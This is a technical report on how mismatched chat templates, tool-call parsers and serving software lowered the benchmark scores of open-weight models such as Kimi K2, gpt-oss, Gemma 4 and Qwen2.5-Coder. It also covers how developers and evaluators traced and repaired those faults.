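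Moonshot does warn about one kind of mismatch. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), says that output quality "may become highly unstable" if a harness fails to return all of the model's past reasoning. The model card shows why with an example. A user asks for three random numbers, and the model generates five in its reasoning but reports only three. The user then asks for the other two, which appear only in the stored reasoning.

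Discarding old reasoning at each new user message, as DeepSeek-V3.2's format does, would hurt K3's performance. If an evaluator's harness did this before rendering, no template could restore the reasoning. K3's encoder accepts reasoning under either `reasoning_content` or `reasoning`, whereas a mismatch between those names could silently erase it in vLLM's version of V3.2.

Moonshot's published scores are a rough reference point. On DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's harness and 67.3 in a much simpler one called mini-SWE-agent. The harness apparently made little difference, so a result ten points lower would justify a close look at the rendered prompts. But most people who need a Jinja port are running compressed copies. Unsloth's range from 610 gigabytes to 1.6 terabytes, and heavy compression can lower scores too. To tell whether compression or the template lowered a score, an evaluator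 would have to run the same compressed copy with both templates.

### The pull request and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot had not merged the pull request by July 29, 2026, and no one identified as a Moonshot employee had replied to it. In August, the notes in vLLM's code still described K3 as having no Jinja template. Some users did get the corrected template through the tester's compressed copies of the model. The descriptions of those copies were going to credit the pull request.

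Moonshot released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei supports the model on its own chips through versions of vLLM and SGLang. The release page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, again tells users to allow code from the repository to run. That code might contain the prompt format, the model's architecture or both, so the instruction does not show whether the model comes with a Jinja template.

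An evaluator also cannot assume that K3's template works for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the stage where a model learns its prompt format. The effort levels may also have changed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists them as low, medium and max, but K3's encoder rejects "medium". However, Willison also reports running K3 at those three levels, so Moonshot's service may accept a setting that the released encoder does not.

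## Kimi K2: a published template that broke tool use

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model had an official Jinja template, but a bug in it broke multi-turn tool calls. According to the changelog on the model card (Moonshot AI, 2025), Moonshot fixed the bug on July 15. On July 18, it changed the template again to make it more robust and updated the default system prompt.

A user named bchenfireworks appears to have supplied the main fix in the pull request *Update tokenizer_config.json*. bchenfireworks explained there that the old template left out all of the model's previous tool calls. A respondent wrote, "We forgot to put that in chat template," and also asked for a line above each tool result identifying the call it answers.

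### What an early run would have measured

Suppose an agent for an airline looks up two of a customer's bookings. With the launch template, the first prompt was correct, and the model could call both lookups. The next prompt contained the two results but not the calls that had produced them, so the model had to infer the calls from the results alone. Ten steps later, the prompt would have contained many results but still no tool calls.

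An evaluation run in those first days therefore tested whether K2 could finish a task without a record of its own actions. The problem would not have shown up in a test that stopped at the first tool call.

With the repaired template, K2's score on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, rose from 14% to 50%, according to bchenfireworks. Moonshot reported 56.5%, second only to Claude Opus 4 among the seven models in its comparison. The lowest of the seven scored 26.5%, so a score of 14% would have put K2 last. The set-ups were not identical (Moonshot averaged four attempts per task, and bchenfireworks gave no number of runs), but a gain of 36 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

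Moonshot's score presumably came from internal software that formatted tool calls correctly. Anyone who downloaded the model that week and got a far lower score could easily have concluded that Moonshot had exaggerated.

The other changes matter less, but they also make early and late runs harder to compare. A template uses its default system prompt when the harness doesn't send one, so the same script could have given K2 different instructions on July 17 and July 19. In August, according to a later copy of its changelog, Moonshot AI added support for messages with a name field and moved the template to its own file.

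### Moonshot's test of other hosts

Many companies sell access to hosted versions of K2, and these versions varied widely in how reliably they handled tool calls. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* (2025) measures the differences by sending the same 4,000 requests to each host and comparing the responses with those of Moonshot's own API. Half of the requests are public, so a host can check its own results.

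The verifier has two main measures. The first is whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. Precision is the share of the host's tool-calling responses that match one from Moonshot, and recall is the share of Moonshot's that the host matches. The verifier combines them into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Moonshot's API scores below 100% against itself because the model's output is partly random. Repeated runs of K2-0905, the September version of K2, averaged 84% and never fell below 82.71%, so Moonshot accepts any F1 score above 80%.

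The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of attempted calls whose arguments fit the tool's formal description. These are some of the results for K2-0905 from November 15, 2025:

| Host or serving program | F1 score | Attempted calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | Baseline | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% |
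| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.00% |
| SGLang | At least 80% | 1,269 | 928 | 73.13% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 544 | 84.47% |

Groq's tool calls were all valid, but they often came on different requests from Moonshot's. Together's came on roughly the same requests as Moonshot's, but more than a quarter were invalid. An evaluator who checked only whether calls were valid, or only which requests triggered them, would have passed one of these hosts by mistake.

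A host can also pass both measures and still perform badly, because neither shows whether the model chose the right tool or sensible arguments. Each request needs only one response, so the verifier doesn't measure how errors add up over a long task. Moonshot also sells access to K2 and gains if its rivals look unreliable. The results for vLLM are more convincing because an outside developer ran the test and traced the failures to their causes.

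### Three faults in vLLM

In autumn 2025, the developer ran K2-0905 on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's API on the same test. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how the developer found three faults, each involving a different part of the path from messages to parsed calls.

The first fault removed the generation prompt, the header that opens the assistant's turn. vLLM requests this header by passing `add_generation_prompt` to the tokenizer's rendering function. For security, vLLM passes only options listed explicitly in the function's signature. K2's function accepted `add_generation_prompt` only through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM dropped the option without an error. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and K2 continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.

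To find the cause, the developer rendered the prompts outside vLLM with K2's own tokenizer and sent the finished text to vLLM's lower-level interface. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights and the template were the same in both cases, so the problem had to be in how vLLM called the template. Moonshot then declared the option explicitly in K2's files, and the developer proposed changing vLLM to pass standard options to other models with the same kind of function.

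The second fault appeared when an earlier assistant message contained a tool call and no other text. The message's content was then an empty string. vLLM converts content to a standard form before rendering, and turned the empty string into a list containing one empty piece of text. K2's template expected a string, so it printed the list itself into the prompt:

`[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`

This fragment of code therefore appeared in K2's prompt just before the model's own past call. Agents often call a tool without adding any text, so a long run could contain dozens of these fragments. Moonshot changed the template to accept both strings and lists.

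The third fault involved tool-call identifiers. K2 includes the tool's name in the identifier, in the form `functions.search:2`, where the number is the call's position in the conversation. In some runs it wrote `search:2` instead. vLLM's parser looked for the name after the dot, found no dot, and discarded the call.

K2 had probably copied the short form from its prompt. Some past calls in the test conversations had identifiers such as `search:0`, and Moonshot's engineers explained that an unfamiliar form in the history can lead the model to write a similar one. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming all past identifiers before they reach the model. vLLM didn't rename them, and an evaluator who followed only the template wouldn't either. Repairing the first two faults also made the short form much less common, so errors in the prompt had caused some of the parser's failures.

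### A repair that worked but was wrong

Users of SGLang, another serving program, had run into the identifier problem in August. liopen's *Kimi-K2 Open-Source Model Tool Call Output Format Anomaly* shows a response in which K2 wrote a random-looking identifier, starting with `call_`, where the tool's name should have been. SGLang's parser didn't recognize the call, so it returned an empty list of tool calls and left the raw markers in the text, but it still labeled the response as ending in a tool call. Because the output never named the tool, a better parser couldn't have recovered the call.

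liopen proposed that the template should build each past identifier from the tool's name and a counter. Another user tried this and confirmed that it solved the problem, but Moonshot rejected the change. The counter restarted with every message, and K2 expects one that runs through the whole conversation. If the model made two calls in its first message and one in its second, the third call would get a number that the first message had already used.

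The modified template stopped the visible failures but still gave the model a history that didn't match its training. Neither side measured whether the wrong numbers hurt K2's performance.

### What the repairs changed

After Moonshot had updated K2's files, the developer ran the verifier on vLLM again.

| Result | Moonshot's API | vLLM before | vLLM after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
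| Valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Valid share of attempted calls | 100% | 88% | 76% |
| Valid calls relative to Moonshot's 1,286 | 100% | 17% | 78% |

The number of valid calls more than quadrupled. (The post's text gives the final number as 971, but its table and Moonshot's published results both have 1,007.) However, the valid share of attempted calls fell from 88% to 76%. Before the repairs, K2 rarely attempted a call, but most of its attempts were valid. An evaluator who tracked only the parser's error rate would have concluded that the repairs had made tool use worse.

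The F1 score after the repairs was 83.57%, within the range of Moonshot's repeated runs of its own API. K2 on vLLM now called tools in about the same cases as Moonshot's version, and the remaining gap was in how often the calls were valid.

K2 sometimes called a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available, such as an image generator. Many of the 318 invalid calls were apparently of this kind rather than format failures. vLLM describes such calls as a known weakness of the model. Moonshot's API uses a component called the Enforcer to stop the model from writing the name of any tool that the current request doesn't offer. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

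Moonshot's perfect schema accuracy therefore reflects the model and the Enforcer together. An evaluator measuring what the bare weights can do should count these invalid calls as the model's own errors. If the goal is to measure what a determined user could achieve, the evaluator should probably add a similar constraint, because anyone running the weights could add one.

Moonshot later widened the verifier to cover image processing, long outputs and full coding tasks. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the odd benchmark scores users sent in came from wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next token. A low score on a third-party host is therefore weak evidence of a template fault until someone has checked those settings. Hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss models differed in similar ways.

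### Gemma 4 and later corrections

Official templates still needed repairs in 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) records that on January 29 the company replaced an incorrect media token in the model's chat template. The company also removed the default system prompt, which it thought might cause unexpected behavior.

Google released Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models, in April 2026 and corrected its template several times over the following months. The description of the July revision on Hugging Face includes four bug fixes:

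- The template had written empty values as `None`, the Python word, and now writes `null`.
- Arguments that arrived as a string had produced a malformed call without any warning. They now cause an error.
- The template now keeps the model's earlier reasoning during a chain of tool calls.
- Two assistant messages in a row had produced unbalanced turn markers.

A user had already been sharing an unofficial template that addressed the same four problems, so for a while it may have suited Gemma better than Google's own. When asked which was better after the July revision, the user leaned towards Google's because Google had designed the model.

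The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs* reproduces the new scores Google published for the 31-billion-parameter model. The telecom part of τ²-bench rose by 10.1 points to 62.7%, Terminal Bench 2.0 by 4.5 points to 25.8%, and BFCL by only 0.4 points. The model's revision history for this period lists changes to the template and documentation but no new weights, so the template probably accounts for much of the gain. Google didn't test the template changes separately, though, and the same update also dealt with truncated answers and speed.

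These figures can't be compared with the launch scores. At launch, The Decoder listed 86.4% for the retail part of τ²-bench, while the figure after the July repairs was 77.6%. Google evidently used a different set-up the second time, so only the differences within the July comparison are much use for judging the update.

A user showed in *fix*, a proposed one-line change to the smaller E4B model's template, that the July revision still dropped the reasoning behind a tool call once a later user message arrived. This might be a bug, or it might be deliberate, as it is in DeepSeek-V3.2. Without a reference encoder from Google, outsiders can't tell which from the template alone.

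Another proposal on Hugging Face concerns runs with thinking turned off. On an ordinary turn, Gemma's template adds an empty reasoning block, which makes the model answer directly. After a tool result, it adds nothing, so the model can still reason. Most turns in an agentic test follow a tool result, so an evaluator could report a score "without thinking" for a model that had been reasoning during much of the task.

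### One name, several templates

Google kept the name Gemma 4 after the July update, and some users complained that it should have become Gemma 4.1. Two evaluators could therefore report different scores for "Gemma 4 31B" even if they used identical weights and made no mistakes. Comparing checksums of the weight files wouldn't reveal the difference.

GGUF copies of a model can have an outdated chat template, since the template is stored inside the file. danielhanchen (2026) added Google's update to one popular set of Gemma 4 files on July 17, but not to the files for the 12-billion-parameter model until July 24. Anyone who had downloaded either set earlier kept the old template until they downloaded the files again or replaced the template by hand.

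A score depends on the template revision as well as the weights, so an evaluator needs to record both. For this reason, the vLLM project tells K2 users which revision of the model's files to use. Keeping the launch revision lets an evaluator reproduce an old result, including the effects of any fault in the template. Moving to the latest revision gives a better estimate of what the model can do, but the older models in the same comparison may then need new runs too. An evaluator who updated K2's template but kept another model's early score could mistake a template repair for a difference in ability.

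## gpt-oss: a 22-point gain after a format repair

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which both use a format called Harmony. OpenAI published a guide to Harmony and a software library that implements it, and the release also included a Jinja template. Even so, researchers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) first measured gpt-oss-120b at 42% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI had reported 62%. After they fixed how their software handled Harmony, the model scored 64.64%.

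The gpt-oss format was public, so nobody had to guess a template. The fault lay in the software that converted the format. The 22-point gain therefore shows how much a format failure can lower an agent's score, but it does not directly measure the effect of a missing template.

### The Harmony format

Each Harmony message has a header and a body. The header names the speaker and, for the model's own messages, one of three channels. According to OpenAI (2025), the model reasons in the "analysis" channel, normally calls an evaluator's tools in "commentary", and answers the user in "final". One reply can contain several messages, so the model may reason, explain its plan to the user and call a tool before it stops.

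To call a tool, the model adds a recipient, such as `functions.count_lines`, to the header. The recipient can come after the speaker's name or the channel's name, and a parser has to accept both. The model usually also adds a marker and the word "json" to declare the type of the arguments, which go in the body. It then emits a special token to signal that it is waiting for a tool, which differs from the token that ends a finished answer.

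Most harnesses never handle this text because they use Chat Completions, an OpenAI interface that many hosts and serving programs copy. Its messages are JSON objects, so the serving stack has to translate them into the model's text format and translate the model's output back. The table shows this translation for the earlier example of a model that counts the lines in notes.txt.

| Part of the exchange | Chat Completions | Harmony |
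|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's instructions | A system message | A developer message; the system message holds the model's identity, the date and the reasoning effort |
| Tool definition | JSON, in a list separate from the messages | A type definition resembling TypeScript code, inside the developer message |
| Reasoning | No agreed field | A message in the analysis channel |
| Tool call | An object with a name and arguments | A commentary message with a recipient, a JSON body and a closing call token |
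| Tool result | A message with the role "tool" | A message with the tool's own name as its role, addressed to the assistant |
| Answer | The content of an assistant message | A message in the final channel |

A harness can easily lose the model's reasoning. Harmony discards old reasoning once the model has given a final answer but keeps it during a chain of tool calls, so the harness has to send it back under the field name the host expects. In *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, OpenAI's Kundel (2025) warned hosts that a badly formatted prompt would at least make the model worse at calling functions.

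The published materials also had faults at first. Users in a Hugging Face discussion found that the template kept old reasoning it should have dropped, and that a settings file did not list the call token as a stop token. One user reported that the model then kept writing past its tool call and went "off the rails". The discussion also revealed a mistake in OpenAI's guide, which Kundel promised to correct. Carrigan's *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes* changed the template to drop the reasoning behind a tool call once a final answer follows.

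### From 42% to 64.64%

The AWS result comes from Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*. They built a harness called Simple Strands Agent and ran 38 models in it. SWE-bench Verified, one of their four benchmarks, has 500 tasks based on real problems in Python projects. The agent gets a description of the problem and a copy of the code, but has no internet access. It reads files, runs commands and edits the code, and the harness saves its changes as a patch. A separate container then applies the patch and runs the project's tests.

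The harness is simple, but it matched or beat the developers' published scores in 61 of 66 comparisons across models and benchmarks. A generally weak harness is therefore unlikely to explain a 20-point shortfall on one model.

The first clue was in the server's cache. The server can reuse its earlier work on the part of the conversation that has not changed since the last step, so the share of the prompt it takes from the cache should rise towards 100% during a run. With gpt-oss it sometimes dropped to zero in the middle. Gupta and colleagues inferred that the conversation the harness sent back no longer matched the one on the server. Since the two should differ only in the model's latest message, they looked there. (They do not explain why the rate fell all the way to zero, when a difference in the last message should have left everything before it reusable.)

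The corrupted tool calls in the logs had either no arguments or a Harmony marker inside the tool's name. The harness treated them as ordinary calls and sent the resulting error messages to the model, which then tried to correct mistakes it had not made.

Gupta and colleagues trace the corruption to the sampling temperature. They used 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If a marker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in the wrong place at each opportunity, it will probably do so at some point in a long run, because an agent writes many thousands of tokens. A lower temperature would make such errors rarer, but OpenAI recommends 1.0, so an evaluator who lowered it would be testing the model under settings its developer did not intend.

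Chat Completions made the slips permanent because the harness stored each turn as JSON and the server rebuilt the prompt from that JSON at the next step. A stray marker that had become part of a tool's name came back as ordinary characters instead of a special token. The tokenizer fault in Kimi K3 did the reverse, turning ordinary characters into a real marker. An interface that passed the original token IDs back to the model would have avoided the problem.

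### One corrupted call

In one run, gpt-oss-120b was fixing a bug in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, and tried to read lines 340 to 380 of add.py. Its call had the right tool name, `file_read`, and the right path and line numbers, but a second channel marker and the word "commentary" followed the tool name. The parser joined all three into one name, and the harness returned an invalid-name error.

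The model responded as if it had used the wrong tool name. Its next reasoning message was "Actually the tool name is file_read. Use that," although it had already used that name. It repeated the call with the same arguments and without the stray marker, but this time it put the call in the analysis channel, and the harness never ran it. The model then stopped trying to read the file and searched the whole project for a line of code. The search worked, but the model had already used two turns trying and failing to read the file.

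Gupta and colleagues say the second attempt failed because it was in the wrong channel. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in the raw output they print, the successful search is in the analysis channel too. One visible difference is that the failed call declared its arguments with the special marker and "json", while the search had "code" in that position.

### What the repair changed

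The researchers made the server report every kind of corrupted call as the same temporary error. When the harness receives this error, it waits briefly and resends the same prompt. The new sample is usually well formed, and the bad one never enters the model's context. The researchers also moved to a corrected build of vLLM, after which the parsing errors fell to zero.

Gupta and colleagues do not give separate scores for the new build and the retries, so it is not clear how much each contributed. They conclude that the fault was in the server's handling of Harmony, but the main text attributes the misplaced markers to the model's sampling, while the caption to the SymPy example says that the server inserted the stray marker. If the model itself misplaced the markers, a new build of the server should have helped only if it tolerated or repaired the mistakes.

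How to interpret the 64.64% depends on whether the server or the model caused the corruption. The repair only removed an outside fault if the server was responsible, but if the model caused some of the corruption, the retries also gave it a second chance after its own errors. As with Moonshot's Enforcer, such retries are fair if the goal is to measure what a determined user could achieve. An evaluator measuring how reliably the model follows its own format would need to count the discarded samples.

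The gain is far too large to be due to chance. The final score is an average over five runs of all 500 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.87 points. Even if the earlier 42% came from a single run, its margin would be only about 4 points. The agent's configuration also stayed the same, which makes this a cleaner comparison than Google's before-and-after scores for Gemma 4.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) helps to put the 42% in perspective. The models have three levels of reasoning effort, and these are OpenAI's scores on SWE-bench Verified:

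| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.9% | 52.6% | 62.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.4% | 53.2% | 60.7% |

AWS ran gpt-oss-120b at high effort, and the corrupted calls lowered its score below OpenAI's result for low effort. An evaluator who suspected that the server was not applying the effort setting could have seen from this table that the setting alone was unlikely to explain the score.

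Even infrequent corruption could have caused the drop. If each corrupted call had ended its run, corrupting about 0.9% of calls would have been enough to lower the score from 64.64% to 42% on tasks of 50 calls, by the same compounding as in the earlier example. Agents can recover from a bad call, so the real rate was probably higher, but Gupta and colleagues do not report it.

### Reproducing gpt-oss-20b with tools

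Even with correct parsing, evaluators still have to decide which tools to offer the model. OpenAI's model card describes its terminal tool only as similar to the one in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and does not include the harness behind the published coding scores. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, tried to reconstruct the missing parts for the smaller model.

gpt-oss-120b had scored 26% on SWE-bench Verified on a public leaderboard. In the logs, the model had called a tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although the harness did not offer one. Mavrin suspected that the model had learned to edit files with `apply_patch` in training. After Mavrin added the tool from Codex, these failed calls stopped.

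To look for other familiar tools, Mavrin gave the model 651 pieces of reasoning from agent logs without defining any tools. The model sometimes called tools anyway, most often one for running shell commands and one for listing directories. Asking the model directly was much less reliable. It gave more than 170 tool names in one group, most of them in fewer than 2% of its answers, so Mavrin checked the names against calls the model had made. The final set contained tools for running commands, listing directories, searching, opening files and applying patches.

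The model's use of the recovered tools also depended on which message defined them. OpenAI's guide puts an evaluator's own functions in the developer message and built-in tools, such as the browser, in the system message. The model did not call the recovered tools reliably when they were defined in the developer message. When they were defined in the system message, it called the directory tool in 98.6% of tests that asked it to explore a project, compared with 29.4% when no tools were defined. An evaluator could therefore follow the guide's rule for functions and still define these tools where the model was less likely to use them.

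Mavrin also wrote a harness that bypasses Chat Completions. It uses OpenAI's library to turn messages into tokens and to parse the tokens that come back, and it retries malformed calls up to ten times. The results were very close to OpenAI's:

| Test of gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Mavrin | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high effort | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
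| AIME 2025 mathematics with tools, medium effort | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

One caveat to the match at high effort is that Mavrin repeated any run that filled the model's context window until the agent reached a final message. This gave the model extra attempts at some tasks, and it is unclear whether OpenAI did the same.

Mavrin credits both the familiar tools and the native format, but did not test either alone. The AWS results suggest the native interface is not essential, because Gupta and colleagues measured 59.84% for gpt-oss-20b through Chat Completions once the parsing errors were gone. Their harness also let the model edit files with `apply_patch`, so the familiar tools may have mattered more.

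Different harnesses can reach the same score, so a matching score does not prove that the recovered tools are the ones OpenAI used. Mavrin did not rerun gpt-oss-120b, so the claim that harness mismatch explains its entire 36-point gap on the leaderboard is inferred from the smaller model's results.

### The same weights on different hosts

An evaluator who rents access to gpt-oss avoids running a server but depends on someone else's settings. In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b at high effort on eleven hosts, with 32 runs of the 2025 AIME mathematics competition on each. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduced the median scores and added an update on August 20, after some hosts had made repairs:

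| Host | First results | August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita and Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |

The AIME has 30 questions, so Parasail was only one question behind the leaders. CompactifAI compresses models, which probably explains its very low score. Azure's result is more instructive because Microsoft confirmed the cause. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort.

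OpenAI's own figures fit this explanation. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.0% on the same competition at medium effort and 92.5% at high effort. Amazon's updated score was also 80.0%, but this match is only a hint, and Willison had no explanation from Amazon.

Azure's problem would be easy to mistake for a template fault. The Harmony format puts the reasoning effort in a line of the system message, and the Jinja template writes "medium" there if it receives no value. A correct template can therefore produce the wrong prompt when the server drops the setting. This error would be visible in a single rendered prompt but not in a comparison of templates.

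On agentic tasks, the same fault could raise or lower a score when an evaluator asks for high effort and unknowingly gets medium. Judging by OpenAI's table, it would lower gpt-oss-120b's score on SWE-bench Verified by about 10 points. But on the airline tasks in τ-bench, OpenAI reported 42.6% for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort and 38.0% at high effort, so the fault might have raised the published score.

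OpenAI offers hosts a script that quickly tests tool calling, much as Moonshot does with its vendor verifier. Kundel says that a working host should have no invalid requests and score above 90% on two measures. One of these, as usually defined, requires every repeated attempt at a case to succeed. The 90% threshold is loose for a long agent run, because a host that corrupts 1% of calls would still clear it, succeeding on five attempts in a row about 95% of the time. Kundel calls the script a smoke test and recommends full benchmarks as well, but the ones OpenAI supplies cover mathematics, science and health questions, and none tests a long chain of tool calls.

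Differences between hosts persisted into 2026. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing hosts with its own server, which runs the official weights according to the developer's instructions. On 500 tool-calling questions from BFCL, gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on some hosts and 37% on the reference server. Artificial Analysis attributes the gap to how hosts parse and format tool calls. It also found that some hosts produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same effort setting. An evaluator can therefore look for a fault like Azure's by comparing the length of the model's output on a host with its length on a trusted server.

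Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists autumn 2026 results ranging from 78% of the reference for Google Vertex to 104% for Amazon, which had been among the weakest hosts a year earlier. The host Together, which had tied for first place on the 2025 mathematics test, scored 81%. The newer index includes tool calls and long documents as well as difficult questions, and Together may have changed its software since then. In both cases, its good mathematics score from 2025 would have been a poor reason to trust it with an agentic evaluation in 2026.

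## Qwen2.5-Coder: from no recognised tool calls to 196 in 200

Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's family of coding models, on 200 cases from the BFCL benchmark. With a set-up based on vLLM's own documentation, vLLM did not recognize a single tool call. After they replaced both the template and the parser, vLLM recognized a call in 196 of the 200 cases. The weights, cases and sampling settings stayed the same.

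A vLLM user named hanXen had already reported the incompatibility in January 2026, and the project closed the report without making a change. hanXen also published the replacement parser and template that Wang and Sang adapted. Wang and Sang wanted to measure how far the mismatch distorts the results of evaluation and training. Besides BFCL, they used 115 retail customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 100 programming problems in which the model could check its code by calling a tool named `run_tests`.

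### Runs cut off before the ability shows

Wang and Sang borrow the word "censoring" from statistics, where it describes an observation that ends before researchers can see the event they are studying. If a patient leaves a five-year study after two years, the researchers know only that the patient survived for two years, so it would be a mistake to count that patient as a death. An agent run that stalls because the parser missed a tool call is similar. The model tried to act, but nobody can tell whether it would have finished the task.

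An evaluator usually does not know which runs were cut short, because the server reports success and returns an empty list of tool calls, just as it does when a model answers directly. Wang and Sang therefore compare the raw text with the parser's output, and count a call as lost only if the text contains one and the parser returned none.

When a parser misses every call, there are no complete runs for comparison. This rules out a common statistical correction for censoring, which assumes that the people who left a study would have fared like those who stayed.

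### A call without its tags

vLLM's documentation tells users to run all models whose names begin with "Qwen2.5" with a parser called Hermes. NVIDIA lists the same pairing for Dynamo, its own serving software. Hermes reads the format shown earlier for Qwen3, with a pair of tags around each call. Qwen2.5-Coder inherited a template that asks for this format, so an evaluator who compared the template with the parser would have found that they matched. The model, however, did not write calls in the format that its template asked for.

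It usually wrote them in a Markdown code block labeled as JSON. For the earlier task of counting the lines in notes.txt, an output of this form would be:

```json
{"name": "count_lines", "arguments": {"path": "notes.txt"}}
```

The response includes the tool's name and the argument but lacks the tags. Because the Hermes parser finds no opening tag, it passes the whole response on as ordinary text. Of the 200 BFCL responses, 166 contained a JSON call to one of the available tools. Wang and Sang replayed the parser's rules on 4,254 stored first responses from all their experiments and found no call that the parser should have accepted under those rules but had missed.

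They then tested every combination of the two templates and two parsers. The table shows how many of the 200 cases produced a recognized call:

| | Original template | Dedicated template |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes parser | 0 | 0 |
| Dedicated parser | 0 | 196 |

The dedicated template uses examples to teach the model a different pair of tags, and the dedicated parser looks for those tags. With the new parser alone, the model still wrote code blocks without them. The model presumably wrote the new tags when only the template was changed, but the Hermes parser still looked for the old ones. Someone who changed one component at a time would have seen no improvement from either and might have ruled out both.

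A more tolerant parser would have worked with the original template. Wang and Sang wrote a program that accepts any well-formed JSON call and applied it to 100 saved responses from a part of BFCL where most tasks require a single call. The program recovered calls from 97 responses, and 92 passed BFCL's official check. The matched template and parser scored 96% on the same cases, so the responses that had scored zero already showed nearly all of this ability. With a tolerant parser, though, the harness might execute JSON that an agent printed only as an example for the user.

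### Zero at every size

Wang and Sang gave the programming problems to five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with the Hermes parser. They also ran Qwen2.5-Instruct, the general-purpose version of the model, with the same template and parser. These are the results per 100 problems:

| Parameters | Coder: recognized calls | Coder: unrecognized calls | Instruct: recognized calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 0 | 1 |
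| 3 billion | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 7 billion | 0 | 21 | 63 |
| 14 billion | 0 | 36 | 77 |
| 32 billion | 0 | 80 | 88 |

An evaluator who counted only recognised calls would have concluded that Qwen2.5-Coder does not use tools at any size. The smallest model tested apparently did not, but the largest tried to call the tool on most problems. The mismatch therefore hid more attempted calls in larger models, and checking a small model would not have revealed the problem in the large one.

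The counts of unrecognized calls are approximate because they come from an automatic search for text that looks like a call. People who checked a sample of 40 calls it found agreed with 36 of them, so the figure of 80 may be closer to 72. The search could also miss calls. The counts followed the same pattern on a random set of 300 problems, at 0, 4, 30, 40 and 81 per 100.

Two quick checks would have misled an evaluator. vLLM's "required" mode, which forces the model to call a tool, could return a valid call from a server that recognized none in normal use. Giving the model firmer instructions, on the assumption that it was reluctant to call tools, could have made the results worse. When Wang and Sang told the 1.5-billion-parameter model that it must call the tool, recognized calls stayed at zero and solved problems fell from 31 to 15.

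The dedicated template and parser did not work well with every model size either. On the programming problems, they produced recognized calls in 84 of 100 cases with the 7-billion-parameter model but in only one with the 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model did not follow the template's examples and nearly always wrote its code directly.

### Mistral, DeepSeek-Coder and Llama

Other model families failed in different ways on the same version of vLLM.

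| Model | What went wrong | Error message | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Calls lacked the tags that the parser looks for | No | A matched template and parser |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | Some calls contained invalid JSON, usually because of unescaped characters in Python code | No | No repair tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The model called the function it was supposed to write instead of `run_tests` | No | A "strict" setting that restricts what the model can write |
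| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | The model repeated the marker that opens a call, and the server rejected the request | Yes | Nothing they tried |
| DeepSeek-Coder | The template never shows the model its tools | No | No fix available |

vLLM recommends a template called "parallel" for Mistral models in the Transformers format, and describes it as much more reliable when a model makes several calls at once. In Wang and Sang's test, this template raised the error rate from 2% to 42%. It adds a system prompt about using tools, so it may have caused more errors simply by leading the model to attempt more calls, but they did not test that explanation. None of their four set-ups for Mistral ran without errors, and they declined to report a success rate for any of them. An evaluator who followed the recommendation and counted errors as failed tasks would have blamed the model for many of them.

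DeepSeek-Coder produced no hidden calls for a parser to recover, because its template leaves out the tool definitions and the model has no way to learn which tools it can call. Searching a rendered prompt for a tool's name would reveal the omission, as with Kimi K3's missing messages. A template that includes the tools would be easy to write, but the model may never have seen such a format in training, so a low score would be hard to interpret.

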